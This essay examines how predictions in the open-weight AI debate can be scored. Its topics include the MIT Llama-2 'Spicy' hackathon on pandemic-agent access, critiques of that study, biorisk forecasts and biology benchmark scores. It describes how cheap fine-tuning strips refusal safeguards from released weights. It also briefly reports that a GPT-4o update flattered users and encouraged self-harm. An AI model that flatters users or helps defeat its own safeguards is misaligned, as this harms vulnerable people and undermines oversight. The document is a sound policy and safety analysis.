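# Conditional and threshold-based predictions in the open-weights debate, and why they are hard to score

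## Open weights, capability thresholds and how a conditional prediction is scored

Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight AI model. Since 2023, researchers, companies and governments have argued over whether developers should keep publishing the parameters of their most capable models. Much of the argument consists of conditional predictions, which have the form "if X happens, Y will follow". Nobody can judge such a prediction right or wrong before X happens. People who want limits mostly warn about future models that pass some level of dangerous ability, while people who oppose them mostly warn about what restriction would cause or ask for evidence of harm first.

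### What releasing weights means

A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that are adjusted during training and determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but copying the finished weights costs almost nothing. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and lets people send requests to the model, so it can watch for abuse and cut off accounts. The developer of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, posts the weights for download. Most developers of open-weight models withhold the training data and training code, so these models are not open source in the strict sense, although people often call them that.

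Nobody can undo the release of a model's weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* with two OpenAI models. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, in April 2025 and restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading from the hosting site Hugging Face more than three million times a month. A hosting site can delete its copy, which stops many casual users, but people who have already downloaded the model can keep it and pass it on. Restrictions on who may download a model are also a weak barrier. Meta tried to limit access to its first LLaMA model in early 2023, but the weights still reached the public.

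Anyone who holds a model's weights can also remove its safeguards, because they control how the model runs. Some safeguards are separate programs that screen requests and answers, and a person running a private copy can leave them out. Others are trained into the weights, so that the model refuses certain requests. Fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on new examples, can reverse that training. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) report that a small number of harmful examples is enough, and that an attacker can get the original model to write them. Even well-meaning users sometimes weaken a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on ordinary data.

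Developers have looked for safeguards that last longer. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the best methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. Removing text on biological hazards before training works better. In one experiment, it made a model more than ten times as resistant to learning the missing skills as methods applied after training did. But a user can still give the model the missing documents when using it. Closed models can also be tampered with, since some developers sell fine-tuning as a service, but the developer can withdraw that service.

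### The two sides

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) made an early and careful case for limiting the release of weights above some level of capability. They granted that open release had so far brought large net benefits and that the models of 2023 arguably fell short of the critical threshold for the most extreme risks. But they argued that for some highly capable models "likely to be developed in the near future", the risks of release might outweigh the benefits, and that developers should then hold the weights back, at least at first.

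On the open-weights side, which opposes such limits, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) examined seven kinds of misuse in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, including cyberattacks, bioweapons and disinformation. They found that in most cases past studies had not clearly assessed how much risk open models add. They also described several benefits: more innovation and transparency, less market concentration, and wider distribution of the power to decide how models behave. Opponents of limits draw on that last benefit to predict that restricting weights would leave control of the technology with a few firms.

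These two papers hardly contradict each other, because Seger and colleagues wrote about future models and Kapoor and colleagues about the evidence on existing ones. Both groups also agree that release is irreversible. Elizabeth Seger and Rishi Bommasani later co-authored Casper and colleagues' paper on the technical problems of managing open-weight risk. Dividing the debate into "sides" is a simplification, since many people hold mixed views.

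### Risk, uplift and thresholds

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing tools and models already allow. Kapoor and colleagues count closed models and ordinary web search in that baseline, so an open model that explains a hacking technique no better than a search engine adds almost no risk. If people compare each new open model only with the one before it, every release can look harmless while the total risk climbs. Ten releases that each raise a risk by 5% raise it by 63% together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contains the same warning but not this calculation. A prediction about marginal risk therefore needs a named, dated baseline.

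Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than without it. Researchers can measure it by giving one group the model and another group only the internet. If 30 people in 100 complete the task with the model and 20 in 100 without it, the uplift is ten percentage points, or a factor of 1.5. Uplift in a laboratory leads to real-world risk only where someone wants to do harm and has no equally good alternative.

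A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, shown by tests, at which a claim or a rule begins to apply. Tse and colleagues write that nobody has yet set out thresholds specific to open-weight models. They think these may have to be lower than the thresholds for closed models, because an open release reaches every kind of user at once, and a skilled team can strip the safeguards and repost the result. They would also judge a model by what a well-resourced group could get out of it after fine-tuning, regardless of how it behaves at release. Their threshold also depends on how well society can absorb the harm, so the same model might be above it one year and below it another. This is reasonable risk management, but it makes predictions harder to score, since people can argue afterwards about where the threshold was at the time.

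Laws often use a compute threshold instead, with the amount of training computation standing in for capability. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A condition based on compute is easy to check because a developer can count operations. But the dispute is about capabilities, which can differ widely between two models trained with equal computation.

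The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones in capability. When a closed model passes the threshold set in a conditional prediction, this lag gives a rough date by which an open one may follow. Casper and colleagues cite estimates of 6 to 12 months for the lag. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

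### Scoring a forecast

Meteorologists were quarrelling over how to mark forecasts long before AI researchers were. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, noted that the subject had been controversial for more than half a century. The rule that now bears Brier's name is, for a single yes-or-no event,

(p − o)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score is a penalty, so lower is better. Complete confidence earns 0 if right and 1 if wrong, and a forecast of 50% earns 0.25 either way.

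Squaring the distance between forecast and outcome gives forecasters an incentive to report what they believe. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) illustrates this with a forecaster who believes an event is 60% likely. If the penalty is the plain distance, announcing 60% gives an expected penalty of 0.48 and announcing 65% gives 0.47, so the forecaster does better by exaggerating. If the distance is squared, the expected penalty is 0.24 for announcing 60% and 0.2425 for announcing 65%. In general, a forecaster who believes the probability is q and announces x expects a penalty of q(1 − x)² + (1 − q)x², which equals q(1 − q) + (x − q)². The forecaster controls only the second term, which is zero when x = q. A scoring rule is called "proper" if forecasters minimize their expected penalty by announcing what they believe.

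When two forecasts of a rare disaster are both wrong, the Brier score can favor the one most people would consider the worse mistake. *The problem with the Brier score* illustrates this with an event whose true probability is 10%. A forecast of 0%, which calls the event impossible, gets a better (lower) expected score than a forecast of 25% (0.10 against 0.1125). A forecast of 10% still beats both, so the rule remains proper, but when the subject is catastrophe, the forecasters being compared are usually both wrong. A logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, penalizes a forecast of zero without limit if the event occurs.

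### When the condition fails

A conditional prediction also needs a rule for the case in which its condition never comes true. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti found one in betting. *Discovering Early de Finetti's Writings on Trivalent Theory of Conditionals* (Baratgin, 2021) traces the idea to a typescript of September 1928. Someone who bets that a coin will show heads if thrown, and then doesn't throw it, cannot claim to have won. In lectures at Trieste in 1932, de Finetti used the example of two people who bet on which team will win a football match and agree that a draw cancels the bet. If the match is drawn, they get their stakes back. A conditional prediction whose condition fails is also void, and earns neither credit nor blame.

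In textbook logic, by contrast, "if X then Y" is false only when X happens and Y does not, and true in every other case.

| Condition | Outcome | Logician's conditional | De Finetti's bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happens | Happens | True | Won |
| Happens | Does not happen | False | Lost |
| Does not happen | Happens | True | Called off |
| Does not happen | Does not happen | True | Called off |

The logician's reading of "if" is useless for scoring predictions because it makes a conditional true whenever its condition is false. Until an open model passes a given threshold, "if a model passes, a catastrophe will follow" and "if a model passes, nothing will follow" are both true on this reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001) gives a numerical example. Someone is 90% sure that Sue will not get a job offer, and thinks there is only a 10% chance that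 she would decline one. On the logician's reading, this person should be 91% confident that "if Sue gets an offer, she will decline it", because the 90% chance of no offer counts in the claim's favour. De Finetti's bets lead instead to the 10% that the person actually believes, because they make the probability of Y given X equal to the probability that both happen divided by the probability of X.

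A prediction scored as void may still be true. "If you touch that wire, you will get a shock" seems true of a live wire even if nobody touches it, and evidence such as a voltmeter reading can support it. The same goes for warnings about open models. Laboratory tests may provide evidence about a void prediction, but they do not settle it as an observed outcome would.

The forecasting site Metaculus runs a scheme of this kind, described in *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023). Forecasters answer the same question twice, once assuming that some event happens and once assuming that it doesn't, and Metaculus scores only the answer whose assumption came true. In the site's example, forecasters put the chance that Alphabet's value would fall below $1 trillion at 56% if Microsoft's Bing reached 5% of the search market, and at 44% if it did not. The format would suit claims about the effects of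 restricting weights. Forecasters could make one forecast that assumes limits and another that assumes none, but only one of the two could be scored for any given country and period.

### A worked example

Suppose forecaster A gives an 80% chance that an open-weight model will pass a threshold T by the end of 2026, and a 10% chance that, if one does, a defined harm H will follow within a year. Forecaster B gives 20% and 1%. In August 2026 an open-weight model passes T.

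The forecast about T can now be scored. A gets (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and B gets (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. The forecast about H can no longer become void, but it stays open until August 2027.

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| T, passed in August 2026 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| H, if no harm by August 2027 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| H, if the harm occurs by then | 0.81 | 0.9801 |

A's lead on T shows better forecasting of capability. It is not evidence that A is right about harm, though people can easily confuse the two in public argument. On H, a quiet year would favour B by less than 0.01, and the harm would favour A by about 0.17. Neither result would show who had the better probability, because one year is a poor test of 10% against 1%. Adding the two rows together would make the comparison worse, because A's lead on T would outweigh any difference on H.

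If no open model had passed T by the end of 2026, A and B would have swapped scores on T, and their forecasts about H would have been void. Under the logician's rule, both forecasters would instead have been right that "if T, then H". That conditional is false only if a model passes T and no harm follows. B gave that outcome a 19.8% chance (0.2 × 0.99), so B, the sceptic, would have had to be 80.2% confident in the warning beforehand, while A, who worried more, would have been only 28% confident.

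### How predictions escape scoring

A and B are easy to score because they gave probabilities, a deadline and a defined event. Predictions in the real debate rarely include all three, though GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.AI, met the condition of one prediction in 2026. In much of the literature, the claim is only that a model "could" cause harm, which is consistent with any outcome.

The condition often has no deadline, so a warning about models of "the near future" can come true or stay pending but cannot fail. A demand for better evidence before any restriction has the same problem if nobody says how much evidence would be enough or by when it should exist. Kapoor and colleagues list the steps that a complete analysis of misuse risk should contain, which helps, but the list does not set the level of risk that would justify restrictions.

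A threshold may also lack a test. Seger and colleagues define highly capable models as ones that do well across a broad range of cognitive tasks, often matching or beating a human. That definition is adequate for a policy paper, but two people could apply it to the same model and disagree. A usable condition would specify the test, the passing score, and whether the model is tested as downloaded or after hostile fine-tuning, since the result could differ.

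The size of the harm also needs defining. Seger and colleagues refer to "significant physical harm or disruption to key societal functions", which leaves unclear whether a ransomware attack that shut one hospital for a week would qualify. A figure for deaths or financial losses, chosen in advance, would settle that. Attribution is harder. Developers cannot see how people use downloaded weights, so an open model might contribute a great deal to an attack without leaving any sign of it. Forecasters deal with such problems through resolution criteria, which are rules fixed in advance for what counts as the outcome, by when it must happen, and who decides.

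The last obstacle to scoring is the hardest to remove, because it arises when a warning works. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) uses the example of Covid-19. Suppose officials impose social distancing whenever a forecast puts the chance of many infections above one half, and distancing always prevents them. A high forecast then leads to few infections and a low one leads to many, so no forecast can be correct. With open weights, a warning might persuade a developer to withhold a model, which voids the prediction, or persuade software companies to fix their products, which prevents the harm after release. In either case, the person who gave the warning may look like an alarmist.

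Boeken and colleagues propose making the forecast conditional on the response as well, for example by predicting many infections if officials do nothing and few if they act. For open weights, this would mean one forecast of harm if developers release models above T without new safeguards, and another if they do not. However, each added condition makes it more likely that a given forecast ends up void. Boeken and colleagues also prove that ordinary scoring rules generally fail to elicit correct forecasts when the forecast itself influences events. Suppose a forecaster thinks harm is impossible under restriction and 50% likely under release. The expected penalty is 0 if a regulator restricts release and 0.25 if it permits it. The forecaster therefore gains by announcing 95% for release and frightening the regulator into restriction, because the inflated forecast is then void and never scored.

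## The 2023 warnings that future models would give access to pandemic agents

In autumn 2023, two papers warned that future open-weight models could help people obtain biological weapons. One was the policy paper by Seger and colleagues. The other, *Will releasing the weights of large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023), described an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Neither paper gave a date by which dangerous models would arrive. Critics attacked the evidence about existing models, supporters replied that the warnings were about later ones, and much of the argument was about what the papers had claimed.

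### The MIT experiment

Gopal and colleagues tested how much a model's safeguards would matter once its weights were public. They used two versions of Llama-2-70B, a language model whose weights Meta had released that July. "Base" was the chat model with Meta's safeguards in place. To make "Spicy", the team took a version that other developers had fine-tuned to answer anything and trained it further on published virology papers. Removing the safeguards cost about $200 and the virology training about $20, compared with the estimated $5 million Meta had spent on computing to train the original.

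Seventeen people from the Boston area took part in a hackathon. The organisers sought participants ranging from complete novices to graduate students in synthetic biology. Participants played terrorists who were open about their plans, and they had one to three hours to find out how someone might obtain the virus behind the 1918 influenza pandemic. They questioned both models and could also search the web. The team chose this virus because it is unlikely to cause another severe pandemic, since people now have immunity to its descendants.

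The requests were openly malicious by design. Even Llama 2's imperfect safeguards could catch a blatant request, so Base's refusals could stand in for those of a future model with nearly perfect safeguards.

Base refused almost every openly malicious request, while Spicy nearly always attempted to answer. The researchers checked the participants' chat logs against their own private checklist of the information a person would need. Nobody collected enough, although one person came very close. Where participants had missed something important, the researchers questioned Spicy themselves and found that it could supply the missing information. They also reported that Spicy could guide a user along the easiest route in 30 minutes if the user could recognise and ignore its mistakes. Novices have difficulty doing that, and the participants lost considerable time to invented facts and citations.

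All but one of the participants found Spicy much more helpful than Base, but that compares a model that answers with one that refuses. The experiment could not measure uplift because it had no group with only the internet. If people using Spicy had collected 60% of the checklist on average, the uplift would have been 50 percentage points compared with a web-only group that collected 10%, and zero compared with one that collected 60%.

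### The step to future models

Gopal and colleagues wrote that existing models "arguably have not yet crossed the threshold" at which open access does more harm than good, then added, "Future models will." They reasoned that anyone can cheaply strip the safeguards from public weights, and that later models will know more and make fewer mistakes. Releasing the weights of a good enough model would therefore give everyone an expert tutor in any subject, with no safeguards against teaching harmful ones.

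The experiment supports only the claim about safeguards. For its other claims, the paper relies on the past pace of AI progress and on extrapolating from Llama 2 towards "greater completeness, accuracy, and accessibility". But the team tested models of only one size and generation, so it had no trend to extrapolate. Testing a weaker model on the same task would have given a second data point.

The paper's prediction is also unclear. The abstract says that releasing advanced models will spread knowledge "sufficient to acquire pandemic agents". Elsewhere the authors make a much larger claim, that future models without proper safeguards will help malicious people cause pandemics. In one sense, the knowledge in the smaller claim had spread before any model did, since the authors acknowledge that websites and scientific publications already contain enough information to map out several routes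 to the virus. They answer that models contribute tutoring, which lets people judge quickly whether an idea is feasible, but the experiment did not measure this uplift.

The paper proposed that developers who release a model's weights, or fail to secure them, should be liable for any catastrophe the model contributes to, no matter who misuses it. Developers would have to carry insurance, as owners of nuclear power plants do. Lawmakers would decide what counts as a catastrophe, perhaps some fraction of the deaths or economic damage of Covid-19.

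This scheme would have produced a probability estimate, which the paper lacks. If an insurer charged $10 million a year to cover a possible payout of $10 billion, it would be implying that the chance of that payout was no more than about 0.1% a year. But a high enough premium works like a ban. One opponent argued online that if governments had required such insurance for open-source software in 1995, developers would have released almost none of it.

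### What Seger and colleagues recommended

Seger and colleagues ran no experiment. Their first recommendation was to hold back models that are too risky to release. They said developers should assess the risks beforehand, including what someone could do by fine-tuning the model, and consider alternatives such as staged release or controlled access for researchers. They also recommended that standards bodies and open-source communities work out which components of a model are safe to publish, and that governments enforce safety measures where the stakes are high enough, for example through liability law, licences or fines.

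The paper says a model might be too dangerous to release if, for example, it could materially assist the development of biological or chemical weapons, enable successful cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or manipulate people very effectively. It does not call for a ban on any existing model, and it says a model too dangerous to release at first might become safe later, as society grows more resilient.

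When critics attacked the paper, a defender quoted a passage in which the authors decline to make "any predictions about how risky the next generation of models will be". The passage is in footnote 30, which follows the list of dangerous abilities under the first recommendation. In the same footnote, the authors say they are not claiming that existing models are already too risky, only that developers need to assess the risks and be willing to hold a model back.

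Much earlier, however, the paper calls it "prudent to assume" that the next generation could be capable enough to make some extreme risks real, and it urges developers and policymakers to act now. The two passages are compatible, because people can prepare for a risk without predicting that it will happen. But the paper gives no probability, so readers cannot tell whether it means 2% or 40%, and a harmless next generation would not have proved it wrong. The paper also quotes an estimate with a timeframe from the AI company Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a similar one to the US Congress, but it doesn't adopt that estimate as its own forecast.

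### The critique

In *Propaganda or Science*, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2023) checked the citations on biological risk in Seger and colleagues' paper and concluded that none provided good evidence for restricting open models. Some were general background on what AI could do. Anthropic's statements were based on tests whose data the company had not published. The most relevant experiment, which shared authors with the MIT study, asked students without graduate training in science to question chatbots about causing a pandemic. It too had no comparison group using a search engine.

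1a3orn wanted evidence that models provide information people cannot easily get elsewhere, and that a lack of such information is what stops would-be attackers. 1a3orn argued that if knowledge accounts for only 0.1% of the difficulty of making a weapon, a model can remove only that 0.1%.

This arithmetic is misleading, because an attacker has to succeed at every step and the chances multiply. Suppose someone has a 10% chance of working out what to do, and then a 1 in 1,000 chance of managing everything else. A model that raises the 10% to 20% doubles the overall chance of success, from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, and it would still double if the other steps were harder. But 1a3orn is right that the absolute increase is small when the other steps are very hard. The overall risk also depends on how many people try.

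The essay's best argument against the MIT experiment is a thought experiment in which nobody invents modern web search until 2020. Researchers could then run the same kind of hackathon with a search engine, show that people found alarming information, and call for limits on search. Most readers would want to know how the participants would have done with a library. 1a3orn argued more generally that a study cannot support a conclusion unless it could also have produced evidence against that conclusion.

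1a3orn also noted that the foundation Open Philanthropy had funded much of this research, and wondered whether it had paid for the conclusion it wanted. Gopal and colleagues acknowledge funding from Open Philanthropy. But the missing comparison group would be a flaw regardless of who paid for the work.

### Current models or future ones?

A co-author of the MIT paper replied in the comments under *Propaganda or Science* that the team had discussed a search-engine group before the event and decided against it. The co-author conceded that, without one, the paper does not show that existing open models significantly increase the risk of bioterrorism by non-experts, but maintained that future models would increase the risk because a language model, unlike a textbook, acts as a cheap expert who can explain and advise.

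The co-author then asked sceptics whether they would bet that language models would have roughly zero impact on pharmaceutical or general biology research over the next 3 to 10 years. Unlike the paper's own prediction, this bet had a time limit, but it was a poor test of the disagreement because someone could expect models to transform drug discovery and still think that a lack of skill, equipment or motive would hold terrorists back. Even a self-described supporter of open source in the same discussion called "AI isn't useful for making bioweapons" a losing argument in the long run. That commenter wanted to know whether AI helps more with weapons than with everything else, and another preferred to ask whether it helps attackers more than defenders.

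Other defenders of the two papers said that critics were attacking a claim nobody had made. One complained that open-source advocates always assume the concern is about current systems, and wrote that "nobody serious" was claiming those systems posed a significant biological risk. Another commenter pointed out that one of the MIT paper's authors had just said the release of Llama 2 harmed everyone on Earth. The first commenter replied that someone who says this might not be truly serious. If "serious" can be redefined to exclude anyone who says such things, no counterexample can refute the claim that nobody serious says them.

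Both sides confused current and future models. Evidence that Llama 2 was harmless would not have shown that its successors would be, and 1a3orn conceded paying too little attention to this difference. But 1a3orn observed that Seger and colleagues made factual claims about the indefinite future, while their policy proposals were for now or soon. Another commenter said that much of the worry among supporters of open weights came from not knowing which future systems the AI safety community would allow developers to release. A defender replied that this uncertainty was itself a reason for caution, since nobody can undo a release. That is a fair argument, but it leaves developers unable to tell whether their next model would be allowed.

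Jeff Kaufman (2023), in *Public Weights?*, traced the confusion to the MIT paper itself. Kaufman worked with some of its authors at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and shared their concern about future models. He complained that the paper did not make clear which of two claims it was meant to support. The first, which he thought it showed fairly well, was that publishing weights is dangerous because others can easily remove the safeguards. The second was that current models without safeguards already help people find the key information for causing a pandemic. Kaufman noted that the researchers could have tested the first claim simply by asking the model some questions. By running a hackathon to see how far people could get, they seemed to be testing the second, which required a comparison group without a model.

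Kaufman guessed that such a group would have done quite a bit worse, though he acknowledged that bettors on a prediction market gave this only a 17% chance. Later controlled studies of uplift provide better evidence than either guess.

### What the texts committed their authors to

| | Gopal and colleagues | Seger and colleagues | Kaufman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models | "Future models" | "Highly capable" models | Public models without safeguards |
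| By when | No date | "Near future" | "Next few years" |
| What follows | Wide access to knowledge for obtaining pandemic agents | Risks that may outweigh the benefits | It becomes significantly easier to cause mass harm |
| How certain | "Will" | "May" | "Pretty likely" |

Gopal and colleagues took the greater risk of being wrong, because they wrote "will" where Seger and colleagues wrote "may". By 2026 developers had released the weights of many models far more capable than Llama 2, so on an ordinary reading the condition in Gopal and colleagues' prediction has been met. But the prediction has no deadline or test of capability, so a defender can always say that the dangerous models are still to come.

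The outcome is also hard to define. A decade without an attack would not refute the paper's main claim, which is about access to knowledge. Its checklist could have been the basis for a testable prediction, for example that by the end of 2026 novices with an open model would collect at least twice as many items as novices with only a search engine. The paper omits the details of the checklist and most of the chat logs to avoid helping an attacker, so a trusted outsider would have had to score the results.

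Nor can the authors argue that their warning voided the prediction by succeeding, since developers went on releasing stronger models.

Seger and colleagues committed themselves to much less. Their central claim is advice about how to make decisions, which can't be scored as true or false like a forecast. They do say that highly capable models are "likely" in the near future, but that is a prediction about capability. A footnote is more specific about the size of the harm than their main definition. It cites other researchers' examples of extreme harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which could serve as a cut-off for scoring. But the paper doesn't set a level of risk at which a developer should hold a model back, so two developers could both follow its advice and reach opposite decisions about the same model.

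Kaufman came closest to an ordinary forecast, though "the next few years" has no clear end. He also made two side predictions with dates, and both were wrong, as closed models advanced more slowly than he expected and open ones faster. He thought OpenAI would more likely than not release GPT-5 in 2024, but OpenAI released it in August 2025. He thought Meta was unlikely to produce a Llama 3 at the level of GPT-4 in 2024, but in July of that year Meta released Llama 3.1, whose largest version roughly matched GPT-4 on standard benchmarks.

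In the discussion of 1a3orn's essay, one commenter thought it "quite possible" that open models above the level of GPT-4 would be banned within two years because of biological risk. Two years later, people could still freely download such models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. But "quite possible" is too vague to score. If the commenter meant a 20% chance, the absence of a ban is only weak evidence against the prediction.

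Even a numerical forecast of catastrophe can be almost impossible to check by waiting. *When is it important that open weight models aren't released* estimates that open-weight models at a certain level of capability would raise the chance of a pandemic like Covid-19 by somewhat more than 0.1% a year. The essay puts Covid-19's death toll at around 30 million, so an increase of 0.1% would mean about 30,000 expected deaths a year. That is precise enough to weigh against the benefits of release. But even if the estimate is right, there is about a 99% chance that ten years would pass without a pandemic caused by such models.

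## Dated and numerical forecasts of biological risk, and what tests have since found

Three forecasts from 2023 to 2025 committed their authors to more than the papers by Gopal, Seger and their colleagues did. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave the US Senate a time window. The Forecasting Research Institute collected yearly probabilities from experts, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated how many deaths openly released models would cause. All three combine a claim about what AI models will be able to do with a claim about the harm that could follow, and one claim can be right while the other is wrong. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, write the expected harm from terrorism as

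attempt rate × success rate × severity

Tests of models, and of people using them, provide evidence mainly about the success rate. They reveal little about how many people will try.

### Amodei's window of two to three years

In July 2023, Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that Anthropic had spent six months working with outside biosecurity experts to study how models might help someone misuse biology. According to the *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), some steps in such misuse require expert knowledge that "cannot be found on Google or in textbooks". Models at the time could fill in some of these steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". Amodei extrapolated to the systems he expected in two to three years and warned of "a substantial risk" that they would be able to "fill in all the missing pieces". His warning applied "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put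 in place". He said the result "could greatly widen the range of actors" with the technical ability to carry out a large-scale biological attack.

Amodei's forecast was about capability and did not predict an attack. The phrase "substantial risk" could mean 10% or 60%, but unlike Gopal and colleagues, he gave a timeframe, which on an ordinary reading ran from July 2025 to July 2026. He also said that bad actors could get around careful developers' precautions by repurposing open models, if those models became powerful enough.

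Some of the hedges soon disappeared. The Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* quotes a spoken version of the same passage that omits the condition about guardrails. A year later, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, wrote that Amodei believed AI systems "could enable large-scale biological attacks by 2025 or 2026". Scoring that version means scoring a different forecast from the original. The missing condition matters especially for open models, because users can remove their guardrails.

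### The Forecasting Research Institute's survey

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a survey, published in 2025, of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. More than half of the experts had worked in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The institute asked participants to estimate the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. It then asked how their estimates would change if AI reached each of 13 levels of capability, and if governments and companies took precautions.

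| What the experts assumed | Median forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The troubleshooting test is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about laboratory work written by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and its collaborators. In the experts' median forecasts, success on this written test raises the risk slightly more than millions of people gaining the ability to make influenza virus, which is odd. Medians from separate questions need not be consistent with each other, but this ordering suggests that the experts' numbers are not precise to a fraction of a percentage point.

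In its short summary of the safeguards in the last row, the institute lists protection against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules) and a legal duty on companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Its fuller description adds a requirement that frontier models be closed, which makes the package more drastic than the summary implies. The 0.4% figure is for the whole package, so it does not show how much of the reduction the experts attributed to closed weights.

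Most of the experts thought AI would reach the capabilities in the survey between 2030 and 2040, and most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The institute, working with SecureBio, found that OpenAI's o3, a closed model, had matched the virologists by April 2025.

### Greenblatt's 100,000 deaths a year

Greenblatt wrote *When is it important that open weight models aren't released* after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic had said it could not rule out that the model would "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use weapons of mass destruction, and it was most worried about biological weapons. Greenblatt estimated that if developers openly released models with that ability, perhaps 100,000 more people would die each year in expectation, "with a lot of uncertainty", than if no such model were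 open and closed models had high-quality safeguards.

The essay assumes that such models would add somewhat more than 0.1% to the yearly chance of a Covid-like pandemic, which accounts for only about 30,000 of those deaths. To reach 100,000, the added chance would have to be about 0.33%, or the average pandemic would have to kill 100 million people instead of 30 million. Greenblatt expects much of the harm to come from a few extreme outcomes, such as a well-publicised attack that inspires many imitators. He also says that the estimate depends heavily on the number of bioterrorists who are at least slightly competent. One commenter thought 0.1% too low. Another doubted that terrorists try to maximise deaths, since they rarely use the cheap and destructive methods that already exist.

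The survey allows a rough check of Greenblatt's figure. The safeguards lowered the experts' forecast by 0.85 percentage points, from 1.25% to 0.4%. If every such epidemic killed only the minimum of 100,000 people, that reduction would mean 850 fewer expected deaths a year. If each were as bad as Covid-19, it would mean 255,000 fewer. Greenblatt's figure lies within this range, but the range is so wide that an estimate could easily fall inside it, and the survey's forecasts were conditional on AI helping amateurs far more than his threshold requires.

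Greenblatt valued the expected deaths at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year and doubted that the ordinary benefits of open release were that large. He still declined to campaign against release. He put the chance of AI systems taking over at roughly 30% and thought open models would reduce it by helping outside safety researchers and making the public more aware of what AI can do. He did want developers to remove virology data from training, which he guessed might cut the biological risk to a half or a third of its size, and to press for better screening of DNA orders, which he thought could remove most of the risk at this level of capability.

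### What the models know

Early studies found little evidence that language models increased biological risk. In 2024, the research institute RAND reported that the models of the time did not measurably change the risk of a biological attack. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), RAND had people plan attacks with and without a model and found no statistically significant difference in how viable their plans were. In a similar OpenAI evaluation with 100 participants, GPT-4 improved the accuracy of their answers at most mildly compared with the internet alone, and the difference was not significant.

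By early 2025, models were outscoring experts on written tests. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the leading model answered 43.8% of the questions correctly, while virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own areas. o3 outscored 94% of the virologists, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. SecureBio has since tested an unreleased model that outscored every expert.

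In December 2025, RAND published a much more alarming assessment, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025). Brent and McKelvey questioned three models from 2024, including Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, about recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. They judged that all three gave accurate instructions and concluded that such models could already guide motivated users towards biological weapons. They also disputed the common assumption that this work requires "tacit knowledge", or skills learned only by practice, citing a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out difficult chemical syntheses to build a bomb. In the first version, in June 2025, they had called for better tests but warned that it might already be too late for these to make a difference.

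In 2024, RAND researchers measured whether people made better plans with a model. In the other RAND publication, Brent and McKelvey examined whether the models' instructions were correct. They had no comparison group, and nobody tried to follow the instructions in a laboratory. Their paper is evidence that an open model released in July 2024 had much of the relevant knowledge, but it does not measure uplift.

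The newest public results for open models are much stronger. In November 2026, Reflection AI released its first open-weight model, Beam, and compared it with 12 other open models, including Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. The table shows results from the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). On every test except the advanced biology one, a model earned credit for a question only if it picked every correct statement and no incorrect ones.

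| Test | Expert mark | Beam | Best open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| Advanced biology problems | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text questions only | 21.1% | 52% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
| Work with dangerous human pathogens | 31% | 61% | 61% (Beam) |

On the pathogen test, even the weakest of the 13 models scored 48.3%, well above the experts' score. Biosecurity specialists chose the pathogens because someone could use them in weapons. The questions cover practical tasks such as isolating viruses and troubleshooting failed experiments.

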